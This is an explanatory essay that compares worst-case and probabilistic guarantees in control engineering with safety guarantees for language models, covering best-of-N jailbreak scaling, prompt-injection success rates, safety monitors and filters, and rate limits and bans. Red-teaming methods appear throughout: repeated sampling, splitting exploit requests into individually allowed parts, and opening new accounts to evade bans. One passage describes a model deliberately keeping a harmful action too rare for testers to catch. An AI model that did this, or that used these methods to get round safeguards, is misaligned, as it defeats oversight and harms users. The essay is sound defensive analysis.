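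The low chances of overload depend on the machines drawing power independently. If a heat wave makes all ten run their fans at full power, the load is 150 kW and the 125 kW supply fails. A chatbot is harmful when several things go wrong together, such as a misleading prompt, an unlucky draw and a filter that misses the result. A developer might reasonably treat these failures as independent for ordinary users, but not for a user who keeps searching for prompts that defeat both the model and the filter, because that search makes the failures happen together.

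### What lies outside the set

Designing for a smaller uncertainty set is easier but leaves out more possible cases. Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007), in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control*, argue that these omitted cases can make a worst-case design more dangerous than one that openly accepts a small risk.

Chen, Aravena and Zhou start from the fact that the designer's set of parameter values never quite matches reality. It may include cases that cannot occur, and designing for those wastes performance. It may also leave out cases that can occur, and some sets must. For example, when an engineer linearises the equation of a draining tank, one coefficient is proportional to 1/√H, where H is the liquid level. The coefficient grows without limit as the tank empties, so no bounded interval covers every level. They also prove that, for a broad class of linear systems with one input and one output,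 there is always some parameter value outside the set that makes the system unstable.

The risk of a worst-case design is therefore

P(outside the set) × P(failure, if outside)

A probabilistic design is guaranteed to work for most of the assumed set of conditions instead of all of it, so its total risk includes failures inside the set as well as outside it. It can still be safer than a worst-case design if it handles conditions outside the set better. A worst-case designer has no particular reason to examine those conditions, having assumed that they never happen.

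Chen, Aravena and Zhou illustrate this with a machine whose output y follows y′ = p·y + q·u, where u is the control signal. The parameter p sets how fast a deviation grows, or dies away if p is negative, and q sets how strongly the control acts. In the first case, both parameters are Gaussian, p with a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 10, and q with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5. The uncertainty set is the square in which each parameter lies within 17 of its mean.

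- Controller A responds with a lag. Its transfer function is 30/(s + 10), and it keeps the machine stable if p < 10 and p < 3q.
- Controller B multiplies the measured deviation by 2, and keeps the machine stable if p < 2q. (The main text of the paper misprints this condition, but its appendix has it right.)

Controller A stabilises every machine in the square. Controller B fails in one corner, where p is close to 7 and q is close to 3, so a designer who follows the worst-case criterion picks A. The table also includes a second case with different parameter values and higher gains.

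| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the machine lies in the set | 91% | 99% |
| Share of the set that B stabilises | 99.98% | 99.56% |
| Controller A (worst-case) fails | 1 in 44 | 1 in 160 |
| Controller B (probabilistic) fails | 1 in 4,900 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| A's failure rate divided by B's | 112 | about 22,000 |

In the first case, A fails whenever p reaches 10, which is only two standard deviations above the mean and not far beyond the square's edge at 7. About a quarter of the machines outside the square are unstable under A. The corner where B fails has a probability of less than one in a million.

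Chen, Aravena and Zhou chose these cases to make their point, and the comparison is unfairly hard on worst-case design. Most of controller A's failures come from its lag. A plain gain of 3 with no lag also stabilises the whole square, and it would fail only about once in 19,000 machines, which is better than either A or B. A worst-case designer could have chosen this controller, but the worst-case criterion ranks it equal to A because both stabilise every machine in the square. The ranking of A and B also depends on the distribution of machines. If every machine in the square were equally likely and none lay outside, A would never fail and B would fail about twice in ten thousand.

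*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, a companion paper by Chen, Zhou and Aravena (2006), compares the second pair of controllers by robustness margin, the size of the largest square that a controller stabilises completely. The margin is 49.6 for A and 46.4 for B. The paper proposes looking instead at how the share of machines stabilised falls as the square grows. Under the paper's stability conditions, A would stabilise 56% of machines in a square of size 100, and B would stabilise 75.5%.

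A developer who trains a model until it refuses every prompt on a list of known attacks is in the same position as controller A's designer. Those refusals give no information about how the model handles slightly different attacks. Testing it on new variants of the listed attacks would show how quickly protection weakens as attacks move away from the list.

### Planning under bounded and unbounded noise

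Model errors usually stay fixed while a machine runs, but disturbances such as gusts of wind arrive afresh at every step. In model predictive control (MPC), a computer plans the next several moves under the stated limits, carries out the first, measures the result and plans again. Most of the theory concerns linear systems,

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + w(k)

where x is the state, u the control signal and w the disturbance. In robust MPC, the designer assumes that w stays in a bounded set and keeps the plan far enough from each limit that no sequence of permitted disturbances can cross it. In stochastic MPC, the designer uses the statistics of w and accepts a small probability of crossing. With Gaussian noise, any disturbance has a positive probability however large it is, and so no finite distance from the limit is always enough. Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Recursively Feasible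 Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback*, say that hard limits can in general be met only for bounded disturbances. A chance constraint takes their place.

How much caution each method requires depends on what the designer knows about the disturbances. For example, suppose a position x should stay below 10. The plan sets a nominal path, and at each step a feedback loop halves the deviation e from that path before the next disturbance w arrives, so e(k+1) = 0.5·e(k) + w(k). The disturbance has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standard deviation of e settles at 0.58.

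| What the designer assumes about w | Promise | Distance to keep from the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | at most 1% violations at each step | 1.34 |
| Never larger than 1.5 | no violations | 3.00 |
| Only the mean and standard deviation | at most 1% violations at each step | 5.74 |
| The mean and standard deviation, roughly | at most 1% violations at each step | 6.74 |

The second row is a robust design that treats disturbances beyond three standard deviations as impossible. It keeps the nominal path far enough from the limit to withstand a long run of maximum disturbances in the same direction. If the noise is Gaussian, the position would cross the limit only about once in ten million steps, even if the nominal path stayed at exactly that distance. Most of the distance is therefore conservatism of the same kind as the 150 kW power supply.

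The third row shows that a probabilistic guarantee can be more conservative than a worst-case one, because the distance has to be enough for any distribution with that mean and standard deviation, including some with very heavy tails. *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets* (Sun, Cescon and colleagues, 2026) also allows for errors in the statistics, and the last row follows it. In one dimension, the paper's set contains every distribution for which √(μ² + (s − 0.5)²) ≤ ρ, where μ is the true mean and s the true standard deviation. For example, with ρ = 0.05 the true standard deviation could be 0.55, and the distance grows by 1.

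In return, Sun and colleagues' design limits both the frequency and the CVaR of the overshoot for every distribution in the set. They simulated a small drone flying into the corner between a wall and the floor while a steady wind pushed it towards both. A controller that relied on the assumed statistics exceeded the risk limit in some tests, while theirs stayed within it in all of them. Their proof assumes that disturbances are independent from one step to the next.

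A controller can guarantee some hard limits even when the noise is unbounded. It chooses its own commands, so it can always keep them within a fixed range. *A Stochastic Tube-Based MPC Framework with Hard Input Constraints* (Karam, Tacchi-Bénard and Fiacchini, 2026) guarantees such a range for the commands but puts only chance constraints on the state.

### Keeping a permitted plan available

A planner that obeys limits can run out of permitted plans. Suppose the actuator in the example can move the position by at most 1 per step, and a gust carries the position to 13. No move of that size is likely to bring it back below 10 by the next step, so no plan is permitted. Recursive feasibility is the guarantee that if a permitted plan exists at the start, one will exist at every later step.

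When noise is bounded, the standard way to ensure that a permitted plan always exists at the next step is to make each plan end in a region where a simple backup controller could keep the system within its limits forever. The rest of the old plan, followed by one move of the backup controller, is then a permitted plan at the next step. This property is called recursive feasibility. Unbounded noise can throw the system out of any such region. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (2026) calls recursive feasibility "generally unattainable" under unbounded noise, and restricts the disturbances to a bounded set. Other researchers have kept the unbounded noise and changed the planner's guarantee.

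Yan, Goulart and Cannon (2018), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints*, limit a discounted sum of violation probabilities:

Σ γᵏ · P(violation at step k) ≤ e, with γ between 0 and 1

At each step, the planner shifts its previous plan by one step, corrects it for the disturbance that just occurred, and sets the new allowance to whatever this plan needs. This guarantees that a permitted plan always exists. Yan and colleagues prove that the original limit e still holds when judged from the start. But late violations count for very little. With γ = 0.9, a violation that was certain to happen at step 50 would use up only 0.005 of the allowance.

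Hewing and colleagues split the state into a nominal part, which follows the plan, and an error, which absorbs the noise. The limits apply to the nominal part, with a distance kept for the error as in the table above. The planner never resets the nominal part to the measured state, so the old plan still meets the limits after any gust. Measurements affect only the objective that the planner minimises. The resulting guarantee is a probability over all possible runs, calculated at the start. If a gust has carried the position to 13, that run has already broken the limit and may well break it again at the next step. Such runs belong to the 1% that the guarantee allows.

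Knaup and Tsiotras (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems*, object that this approach can be overly conservative because it fixes its feedback rule in advance and does not use the latest measurement in the constraints. They say every earlier method for unbounded noise relaxed either the safety limits or the requirement to plan from the measured state. Their method recomputes the feedback at every step and handles systems whose equations change over time. It requires each plan to end with the state's mean in a chosen region and its covariance below a cap. But to guarantee feasibility, it too starts each plan from the predicted distribution instead of the measurement.

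All of these promises concern one step at a time or discount the future. A promise that the system will never fail during a whole run is much stronger. Designers often divide the allowed probability of failure equally among the steps, so a 1% limit over 1,000 steps becomes 0.001% at each step. This is safe but cautious, and it doesn't work when the run has no end. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) shows that a limit on ever failing can be met only if the probability of a first failure at step t falls towards zero fast enough as t grows.

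Even under unbounded noise, the chance of ever crossing a limit can stay small if the noise fades. Suppose that the expected squared distance from the target starts at 1 and halves at each step, and that the limit is 10 away from the target. The chance of ever crossing it is then at most (1 + ½ + ¼ + …)/100, or 2%. If the noise keeps its strength, as in the earlier example, the system will eventually cross the limit. A chatbot service with a constant failure rate per reply will also fail eventually, so a guarantee about its total failures has to be limited to a stated period or number of replies.

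### How far the analogy with text holds

Full-support sampling resembles unbounded noise because the worst outcome always remains possible and the designer can only limit its probability. Truncated sampling resembles the engineers' habit of cutting off the tails of the noise, but it is a stronger measure. Truncation prevents the removed tokens from being sampled, whereas assuming that gusts never exceed 1.5 doesn't prevent stronger gusts. However, the removed tokens may not be the harmful ones.

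Karam and colleagues' hard limits also have a counterpart in language models. The software that runs a model controls which tokens the model emits, so it can enforce an exact ban on a string, just as a controller can keep its commands within a range. A text's effect on its reader is more like the state of the machine, which the controller influences but does not set.

The calculations in the table do not carry over to language model outputs, because they rely on a measured distance to failure. A position of 8 is 2 away from the limit of 10, and a gust of known size uses up a known part of that distance. An unfinished reply has no such distance, since one more token may turn a warning into an instruction, and a harm score for the text so far is only a prediction of how it will end.

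Text also lacks usable equations of motion. Each step appends a token whose probabilities the network computes exactly, but no equation relates the present text to the harm of the finished reply. In the example, feedback halves every deviation, so the distance stays finite after any number of steps. A language model conditions all later tokens on a bad one, so it may continue in that token's direction instead of correcting it. Even the more general control methods need regularities of this kind. *Predictive control for nonlinear stochastic systems* (Köhler and Zeilinger, 2024) handles nonlinear systems with unbounded noise, but its distance calculations require smooth equations, a bound on the covariance, and a measure of distance under which neighbouring trajectories converge. *Stochastic Data-driven Predictive Control of Linear Systems with Sub-Gaussian Disturbances* (2026) builds the predictor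 from recorded data, but only for linear systems and noise with light tails.

In other respects a developer is better off than a control engineer. An engineer has to estimate the statistics of the wind, whereas a developer can read the probability of every token, change it, and repeat the draw as often as needed. The software can also check a finished reply before anyone sees it, which is impossible with a drone's movement. These advantages apply only to the sampler's randomness. Users choose their prompts, and some try to cause a failure, so those prompts are more like an opponent's moves in a game than random noise.

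The distinction between a guarantee from the start and a guarantee from the present state does apply to language models. Even if only 1% of all conversations lead to harm, harm can be nearly certain in the few that have already gone wrong. The overall figure offers little protection to a user in one of those conversations, so a developer who wants to protect that user needs a limit that depends on the conversation so far.

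Recursive feasibility is easier to ensure for a chatbot than for a drone. If a refusal counts as harmless, the system always has a permitted move, as long as it checks the reply before showing it. InferenceGuard lacked this advantage because it had no fixed refusal to fall back on. A system that streams its text can lose the advantage too, because the user may read the harmful part before the filter stops it. For a model that acts on other systems, stopping may itself do damage, for instance halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database. Such a model needs a safe way to finish from every point it can reach, as the bounded-noise planners have.

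## Should the worst case be taken over users, over random draws, or both?

A user can choose a prompt to cause harm, but nobody chooses the random draw that follows. This is a reason for a guarantee to cover the worst prompt while limiting only the probability of a bad draw. The reason is weaker when a user can send the same request thousands of times and keep the worst reply, so the guarantee also needs to state how many attempts it covers.

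### Three guarantees

Let U be the uncertainty set of prompts, and let D(x) be the share of a service's traffic made up of prompt x. With a harm threshold τ and a violation probability δ, a developer can promise one of the following:

- **Worst case over prompts and draws:** C(x, y) ≤ τ for every x in U and every y with P(y | x) > 0
- **Worst case over prompts, probability over draws:** P(C > τ | x) ≤ δ for every x in U
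- **Average over both:** Σ D(x)·P(C > τ | x) ≤ δ

A developer who cares about average harm can replace the probability with the mean of C and δ with a budget d.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 prompts equally often. For 999 of them the probability of a harmful reply is one in a million, and for the remaining one it is 28%. The average is 0.028%, which is within a limit of δ = 0.1%, but the worst prompt's probability is 280 times the limit. If the worst case is also taken over random draws, all 1,000 prompts fail, because each can produce a harmful reply. Gaps this wide occur in practice. In the rewording test by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful reply to one request rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

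Most published safety scores average over both users and random draws. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model responded harmlessly to 99.53% of harmful requests on the company's chat site and to 94.67% through the API with no system prompt. The requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Such an average can be high even if the model responds harmfully to one wording of a request most of the time.

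A safety guarantee can be based on the worst of the next n prompts, a standard between the average prompt and the worst possible one. If F(q) is the share of prompts whose probability of a harmful reply is at most q, then the chance that at least one of n independently sampled prompts has a probability above q is 1 − F(q)ⁿ. For example, if one prompt in 1,000 has more than a 10% chance of a harmful reply, a service that receives 1,000 prompts has a 63% chance of receiving at least one such prompt. Angell and colleagues tested this method on 7,725 reworded requests. They estimated F from 30% of the requests and reliably predicted the worst cases among the rest at several levels of q. The method assumes that future prompts resemble past ones, so it suits ordinary users better than one searching for a weak spot.

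The order of the maximum and the average also depends on whether the user chooses a prompt before or after the random draw. Suppose the sampler tosses a coin, and prompt A produces a harmful reply on heads and prompt B on tails. A user who must choose before the toss succeeds half the time, while one who already knows the result can succeed every time. Users who can fix the sampler's random seed can also succeed every time, because they can find out in advance what each prompt will produce. In a conversation, the user sees each reply before choosing the next prompt, so a worst case over users must cover strategies as well as single prompts.

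### Is the random draw an opponent?

In a single attempt, a designer seems to have little reason to treat the random draw as an opponent, because a random number generator has no aim and doesn't respond to the design. Taking the worst case over draws would also discard their probabilities, which are the one thing a developer can know exactly about them.

Estimates of very small probabilities may be wrong, which is one argument for taking the worst case over random draws as well. The natural response is a stricter δ, since treating every possible reply as certain would discard the estimate. Another argument is that some harms are so severe that no frequency is acceptable. An exact block is worth having for those harms where it is possible, but where it isn't, the designer still has to lower the probability.

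A more troubling possibility is that a model might deliberately keep a harmful action too rare for testers to notice, and perhaps save it for the moments when it mattered most. Anthropic tests whether Claude can deliberately take an action very rarely, as one of the capabilities that could help a model evade safeguards. If a model hid a harmful action this way, the probabilities measured in tests would be a poor guide to those in use, but a zero-probability guarantee would be no easier to achieve.

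### The user as an opponent in a game

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, adapt the worst-case games of control engineering to conversations between people and AI systems. Their state z is the AI's internal representation of the interaction so far. A margin ℓ(z) measures how far the state is from a failure, such as an injury or financial ruin, and is negative once a failure has occurred. The value of a state is

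V(z) = max over AI policies, min over user policies, of the lowest ℓ reached at any later time

V(z) is a maximin value. The AI chooses the policy that keeps the lowest margin as high as possible, assuming the user behaves in the way that makes that margin as low as possible. If V(z) is at least zero, the AI has some way to avoid failure whatever the user does.

"Whatever the user does" covers only a set H(z) of actions that the designer considers possible in state z. Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot says to take a bowl, the child may later put a metal one in the microwave. If H(z) contains everything a person could physically do, the child could microwave metal after any advice, or after a refusal, so every reply has a negative value and the game's values don't distinguish good advice from bad. If H(z) instead excludes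 harmful acts by people who know the consequences, telling the child to use a microwave-safe bowl becomes safe, while the vaguer advice remains unsafe.

Shrinking the set therefore makes the analysis less pessimistic, and Bajcsy and Fisac suggest leaving out this kind of knowing recklessness. That works for accidents but would be a mistake for misuse, because it would remove the people the developer wants protection from. A set for misuse has to include deliberate harm and limit something else, such as the number of attempts.

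They plan against the worst user because the AI cannot observe a person's beliefs and intentions, and so cannot be sure what the person will do next. They add that the method needs no estimate of how likely each behaviour is. It therefore also protects people who behave unlike the majority in the training data. This is a good argument for including unusual users, but someone still has to decide what H(z) includes, and that decision depends on a judgement about what is plausible.

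To solve the game, Bajcsy and Fisac break it into single rounds:

V(z) = max over a, min over h in H(z), of min{ℓ(z), E[V(z′)]}

Here a is the AI's action, h is the user's, and z′ is the next state. The recursion takes a minimum over what people choose and an expectation over what the AI observes of the world, such as the results of a web search.

This mixture is sensible, but it supports a weaker promise than Bajcsy and Fisac's starting point, that failure never happens. Suppose a step is equally likely to lead to a state with value 3 or a state with value −1. The average is 1, so the step counts as safe, although half the time it leads to a state from which the worst user can force a failure. Promising that failure never happens requires taking the minimum over observations too. A designer who uses the average should also limit the probability of reaching a state with a negative value.

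Bajcsy and Fisac concede that an AI which only played this game would be "likely overcautious and unable to provide value to its users". They propose a safety filter with three parts. A fallback policy is designed only to avoid failure, a monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after the AI's proposed action, and an intervention rule replaces the action if the check fails. They prove that a system that starts in a safe state stays safe for any user behaviour in H(z), provided the monitor is accurate.

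The theorem holds for any policy that proposes actions, including one that draws them at random. Since the monitor checks each proposal after the draw, a very unlucky draw is no more dangerous than a typical one. The filter therefore gives a worst-case guarantee over draws without removing anything from the model's support. But this guarantee requires the monitor to recognise every dangerous proposal, and for open-ended text the monitor is itself a learned model. Bajcsy and Fisac expect that learned components "will likely limit us to statistical assurances in the foreseeable future", and warn that even high-confidence assurances do not rule out extremely rare disasters.

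### Predicting where a partial reply will end

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, built a filter of this kind for single replies. Reachability analysis works backwards from failures to find every state that leads to one. Their state is the language model's hidden vector for the latest token, and a failure is text that a classifier trained on tweets rates as more likely offensive than not. They trained a small network to predict the lowest safety margin the reply will reach before it ends. If the prediction is zero or below, the monitor raises an alarm.

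The method assumes greedy decoding, so each partial reply has only one possible ending, and the user plays no part after the prompt. The "worst case" is therefore the worst moment along a single path. With full-support sampling, every partial reply has some offensive ending, so a worst case over draws would classify every state as dangerous. To extend the method to sampled text, a designer would have to predict the probability of an offensive ending and set a limit on it.

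On Llama2-7b, the version that tracks risk at every token flagged 98.5% of the replies that ended up offensive and passed 75.0% of the others. A simpler version, trained only on how replies ended, flagged 96.0% of the offensive replies and passed 84.0% of the others. One earlier monitor flagged every offensive reply but passed only 0.5% of the inoffensive ones. The first version warned 7 to 10 tokens ahead on average, early enough to stop the reply before the user sees the offensive part.

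False alarms are still common. On one test set, 14% of Llama2-7b's unfiltered replies were offensive. At that rate, the monitor that tracks every token would flag about 35% of replies, and three in five of its alarms would be false.

Karnik and Bansal also used the predicted margin to steer the model. When it was too low, the software tried small random changes to the hidden vector and kept the one with the best prediction. Among prompts that had produced offensive replies, steering made between 54% (Falcon-7B) and 85% (Qwen2-1.5B) of the replies inoffensive. The other 15% to 46% remained offensive, so the learned filter fell short of the theorem's guarantee even without random draws or an adversary. Steering also made the text less coherent: one reply asked the reader to imagine being in the shoes of a snowstorm. The classifier covers only offensive language, so the results are little evidence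 about dangerous instructions that are politely worded.

### How repeated attempts give the user control of the draw

Suppose that a request draws a harmful reply with probability p. If attempts are independent, the probability of at least one harmful reply in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each independent attempt has a probability p = 1 in 10,000 of producing a harmful output, the probability of at least one is 1% after 100 attempts, 9.5% after 1,000 and 63% after 10,000. It reaches 95% after about 3/p attempts, here 30,000. For any p above zero, it approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows. A guarantee that must hold for a user with unlimited attempts therefore has to cover the worst possible draw, even though the user cannot control any single draw.

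Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five open models, and their results show how much this matters. The table gives the share of requests that drew a harmful reply.

| Model | Greedy decoding, one reply | At least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

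Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 look almost equally safe under greedy decoding, but after 10,000 samples the gap between them is 47 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples. A developer who compares models on one reply per request may choose the wrong one.

These figures are reliable only if the judge is very accurate. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of perfectly safe requests would end up in the right-hand column. The judge's errors can't be that common everywhere, because for 82% of the requests sent to Olmo-3-7B, it flagged none of the 10,000 replies. But it may make more mistakes on other models' replies, so the figure for Llama-3.1-8B is less certain than the general pattern.

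Repeated attempts also don't help every user equally. Someone who wants a model to write an insult can see at once which reply worked, but a user who wants instructions for a task they don't understand may get one correct answer among many wrong ones and be unable to tell which it is. A person in distress who receives a reply encouraging self-harm wasn't trying to get one, so p for a single reply matters more in that case than the result of 10,000 attempts.

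A guarantee that takes repetition into account can state an attempt budget N and an acceptable chance of success ε, and require

P(at least one harmful reply in N attempts) ≤ ε, for every strategy in U

If the attempts are independent and p is the same each time, p can be at most about ε/N. For example, keeping the chance of at least one success in 400 attempts to 1% requires a p of at most about 1 in 40,000. The budget makes the guarantee more conservative in a controlled way, much as a limit on the CVaR becomes stricter when α shrinks to 1/N.

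### How risk grows with the number of attempts

The formula with a single p fails for a collection of requests, because some are much easier to break than others. The easy ones give way early and the resistant ones remain. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of p across requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. (This α is unrelated to the tail fraction in CVaR.) For large N, the share of requests that draw at least one harmful reply is then approximately

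1 − K·N^(−α), with K = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Instead of falling exponentially, the share of unbroken requests shrinks by the same factor each time N grows tenfold. The table uses α = 0.4 and β = 4, values from one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, which give an average p of 9.1%.

| Attempts per request | Broken, if every request has p = 9.1% | Broken, if p varies as above |
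|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 74% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 89% |

Plugging an average into the simple formula therefore overstates the risk at large N. A larger α makes the share of broken requests approach 100% faster. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but its formulas are clear.)

Feng and colleagues tested the law on 159 harmful requests, using three automated attack methods, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests broken after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which estimated p separately for each request, had an average error of 12.04 points because it assigned p = 0 to any request that had not been broken in 100 attempts, implying that it never would be. In one case, the true share was 92.6%, the simpler method predicted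 77.2%, and the law predicted 89.4%.

The ranking of attacks can change with N as well. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method was less successful than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the 15th. Feng and colleagues also estimated how many attempts per request it would take to break 95% of requests. In three cases, they predicted 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223, respectively.

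The evidence supports extrapolating about tenfold, from 100 attempts to 1,000. Extrapolating much further is riskier because a Beta distribution gives no request a p of exactly zero, so the predicted share of broken requests always climbs toward 100%. If an exact filter blocked some requests completely, the true curve would level off below 100%. The law also assumes that attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from refusals could do better, and a provider who notices the attempts could stop them. The measured share also depends on the judge. For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, one judge counted 97.6% of requests as broken after 1,000 attempts and the other counted 88.0%.

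### What developers report

Developers report success rates over repeated attempts mainly for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read. The attacker is a third party, and each attempt may use a different text, so the rates combine the effects of prompt choice and random sampling. The table compares the reported rates with those the simple formula predicts from the first attempt.

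| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Most attempts reported | Simple formula at that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 17.8% | not given | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% after 15 | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% |

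The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the rest from Anthropic's September system card. The tests differ, so the rows don't measure progress between models. Within each row, the attack success rate grows more slowly than the simple formula predicts, as expected if some tasks are much harder to attack than others. The best safeguards reported lowered the rate for Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, the rate was zero even without safeguards.

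For Fable 5.1, the difference from the formula is mostly rounding. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, which gives 1.0% after 15 attempts. For the strongest model from another developer, the rate after 15 attempts was 9.2%. But the benchmark uses a fixed collection of attacks that had worked in public competitions. Anthropic excludes models that were targets in those competitions, because attackers had tailored their attacks to those models. The 1.0% therefore applies to 15 attempts using attacks from that collection, and a determined attacker who studied Fable 5.1 might do better.

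Developers vary a good deal in how they report repeated attempts. VentureBeat compared documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, and Google and Meta showed no figures for repeated attempts. A single score doesn't show whether the success rate would level off or keep rising with more attempts.

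### Keeping the number of attempts small

A provider can lower the risk from repetition without changing the model by limiting the number of attempts, N. A rate limit caps requests per hour or day, but a patient attacker can wait. With a daily limit of 100, 10,000 attempts take 100 days. A ban is more effective because it ends the attempts.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 1 in 10,000, and a monitor notices 1% of failed attempts and bans the account at once. The attacker gets about 100 attempts on average and has about a 1% chance of success before the ban, compared with 63% over 10,000 attempts without a ban. Even a monitor that misses 99% of attempts can therefore greatly reduce the risk. The provider has to keep records to link attempts made weeks apart. Users of Claude Fable 5 must allow Anthropic to retain their data for 30 days, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos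 5*, thezvi's blog review of the model's system card.

Bans can also be too conservative. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000 and a single flag leads to a ban, a user who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 9.5% chance of being banned. Banning only after a third flag reduces this to about 0.015%, while the attacker's chance of success rises only from 1% to 3%. The calculation assumes independent errors, but a security researcher whose ordinary work looks suspicious would collect flags much faster.

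The main weakness of bans is that an attacker can open more accounts. With a 1% chance of success per account, 100 accounts bring the chance of at least one success back to 63%. The protection then depends on how hard it is to get a new account and whether the provider can recognise the same person behind several of them. The provider could return the same reply whenever a prompt is repeated, which would stop a user from redrawing it, but the user could get a new draw by changing one word.

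The provider should count every reply drawn rather than every conversation, because many chat programs let a user go back and regenerate a reply. Suppose that a harmful outcome requires three replies in a row, each with a probability of 10%. A user who has to start again after every failure needs about 1,110 replies on average, while one who can return to the last success needs only about 30. In Anthropic's internal test of its cybersecurity safeguards, an automated attacker gets up to 400 calls and can rewind the conversation after a refusal. A limit on the number of conversations would miss most of those attempts.

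Some misuse needs few attempts because no single reply is harmful. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help reproduce known software exploits and reported 11 candidate failures. In 10 of them, the testers had split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually. Four of those 10 sessions ended in a working exploit, each time with help from a second, weaker model. Neither limiting repeated draws nor scoring each reply separately for harm addresses this.

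No provider can count attempts or ban users for open models such as the five that Angell and colleagues tested. A user who downloads the weights can draw as many replies as their hardware allows and can also change the sampler. The developer can't promise a small N, so any guarantee against deliberate misuse has to hold for a very large N.

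## Should the limit be on average harm or on the frequency of failures?

A limit on average harm differs from a limit on the frequency of harmful replies only because some harmful replies do more damage than others, ranging from a rude remark to help with a weapon. An average accounts for severity, but someone has to assign a number to each harm, and low harm in some cases can hide high harm in others. A limit on frequency needs only a threshold for what counts as harmful, but it ignores how far a reply goes beyond that threshold. Averages are the better guide for common, moderate harms. Irreversible harms, and harms that fall mostly on a few people, need separate limits.

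### Where the two limits agree

If the judge scores every reply 0 or 1, the average is

E[C] = 0 × P(C = 0) + 1 × P(C = 1) = P(C = 1)

A budget of d = 0.001 on the mean is then the same requirement as a violation probability of δ = 0.1%. If every failure scores 50 instead of 1, the equivalent budget is 50 times as large.

A limit on average harm and a limit on the frequency of failures can lead to different decisions when failures vary in severity. Suppose system A gives a reply with a harm score of 1 in 1% of draws, system B gives a reply with a score of 100 in 0.01% of draws, and all other replies score 0. Both systems have a mean score of 0.01, so a limit on average harm treats them the same. If at most 0.1% of replies may do any harm, A fails and B passes. The result reverses if the rule is instead that at most 0.001% of replies may score above 10.

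Each limit still constrains the other a little. By Markov's inequality, if scores are never negative,

P(C > τ) ≤ E[C]/τ

so a mean of 0.01 allows at most 0.1% of replies to score above 10. In the other direction, if no reply can score more than M, then E[C] ≤ τ + M·P(C > τ). With M = 100, τ = 1 and a 0.1% limit on violations, the mean could still be as high as 1.1. If the scale has no top, a limit on frequency puts no limit on the mean at all.

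Failures can also concentrate on a few prompts. In one service, every prompt draws a harmful reply 1% of the time. In another, one prompt in 100 draws a harmful reply every time and the rest never do. If each reply is scored only as harmful or not, average harm and the overall frequency of failures are 1% in both services. A limit on the share of prompts that fail more than 5% of the time would distinguish them, because that share is zero in the first service and 1% in the second.

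### The case for averages

At a billion replies a day, one failure per million replies means 1,000 failures a day, or 365,000 a year. Reducing this to one a day would require a failure rate of one in a billion. If the failures are independent, the daily count will nearly always fall between 900 and 1,100, so at this scale the average closely predicts the actual total.

Whether 1,000 failures a day are tolerable depends on how harmful they are. A thousand rude remarks might be tolerable, but a thousand replies encouraging suicide would not be. Average harm reflects this difference in severity, while a count of replies above a single harm threshold does not. A developer could set several thresholds and allow fewer failures at each higher one, but choosing those limits still involves deciding how much worse one harm is than another.

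Measuring average harm also lets developers compare it with lost help. Suppose a stricter filter would prevent 900 of the 1,000 daily failures but block one harmless request in 10,000, or about 100,000 a day. That is about 111 lost answers for each failure prevented, so the filter is worth having if a failure is at least 111 times as bad as a lost answer. Under a limit on frequency, a developer might have to install the filter without any way to tell whether it does more good than harm.

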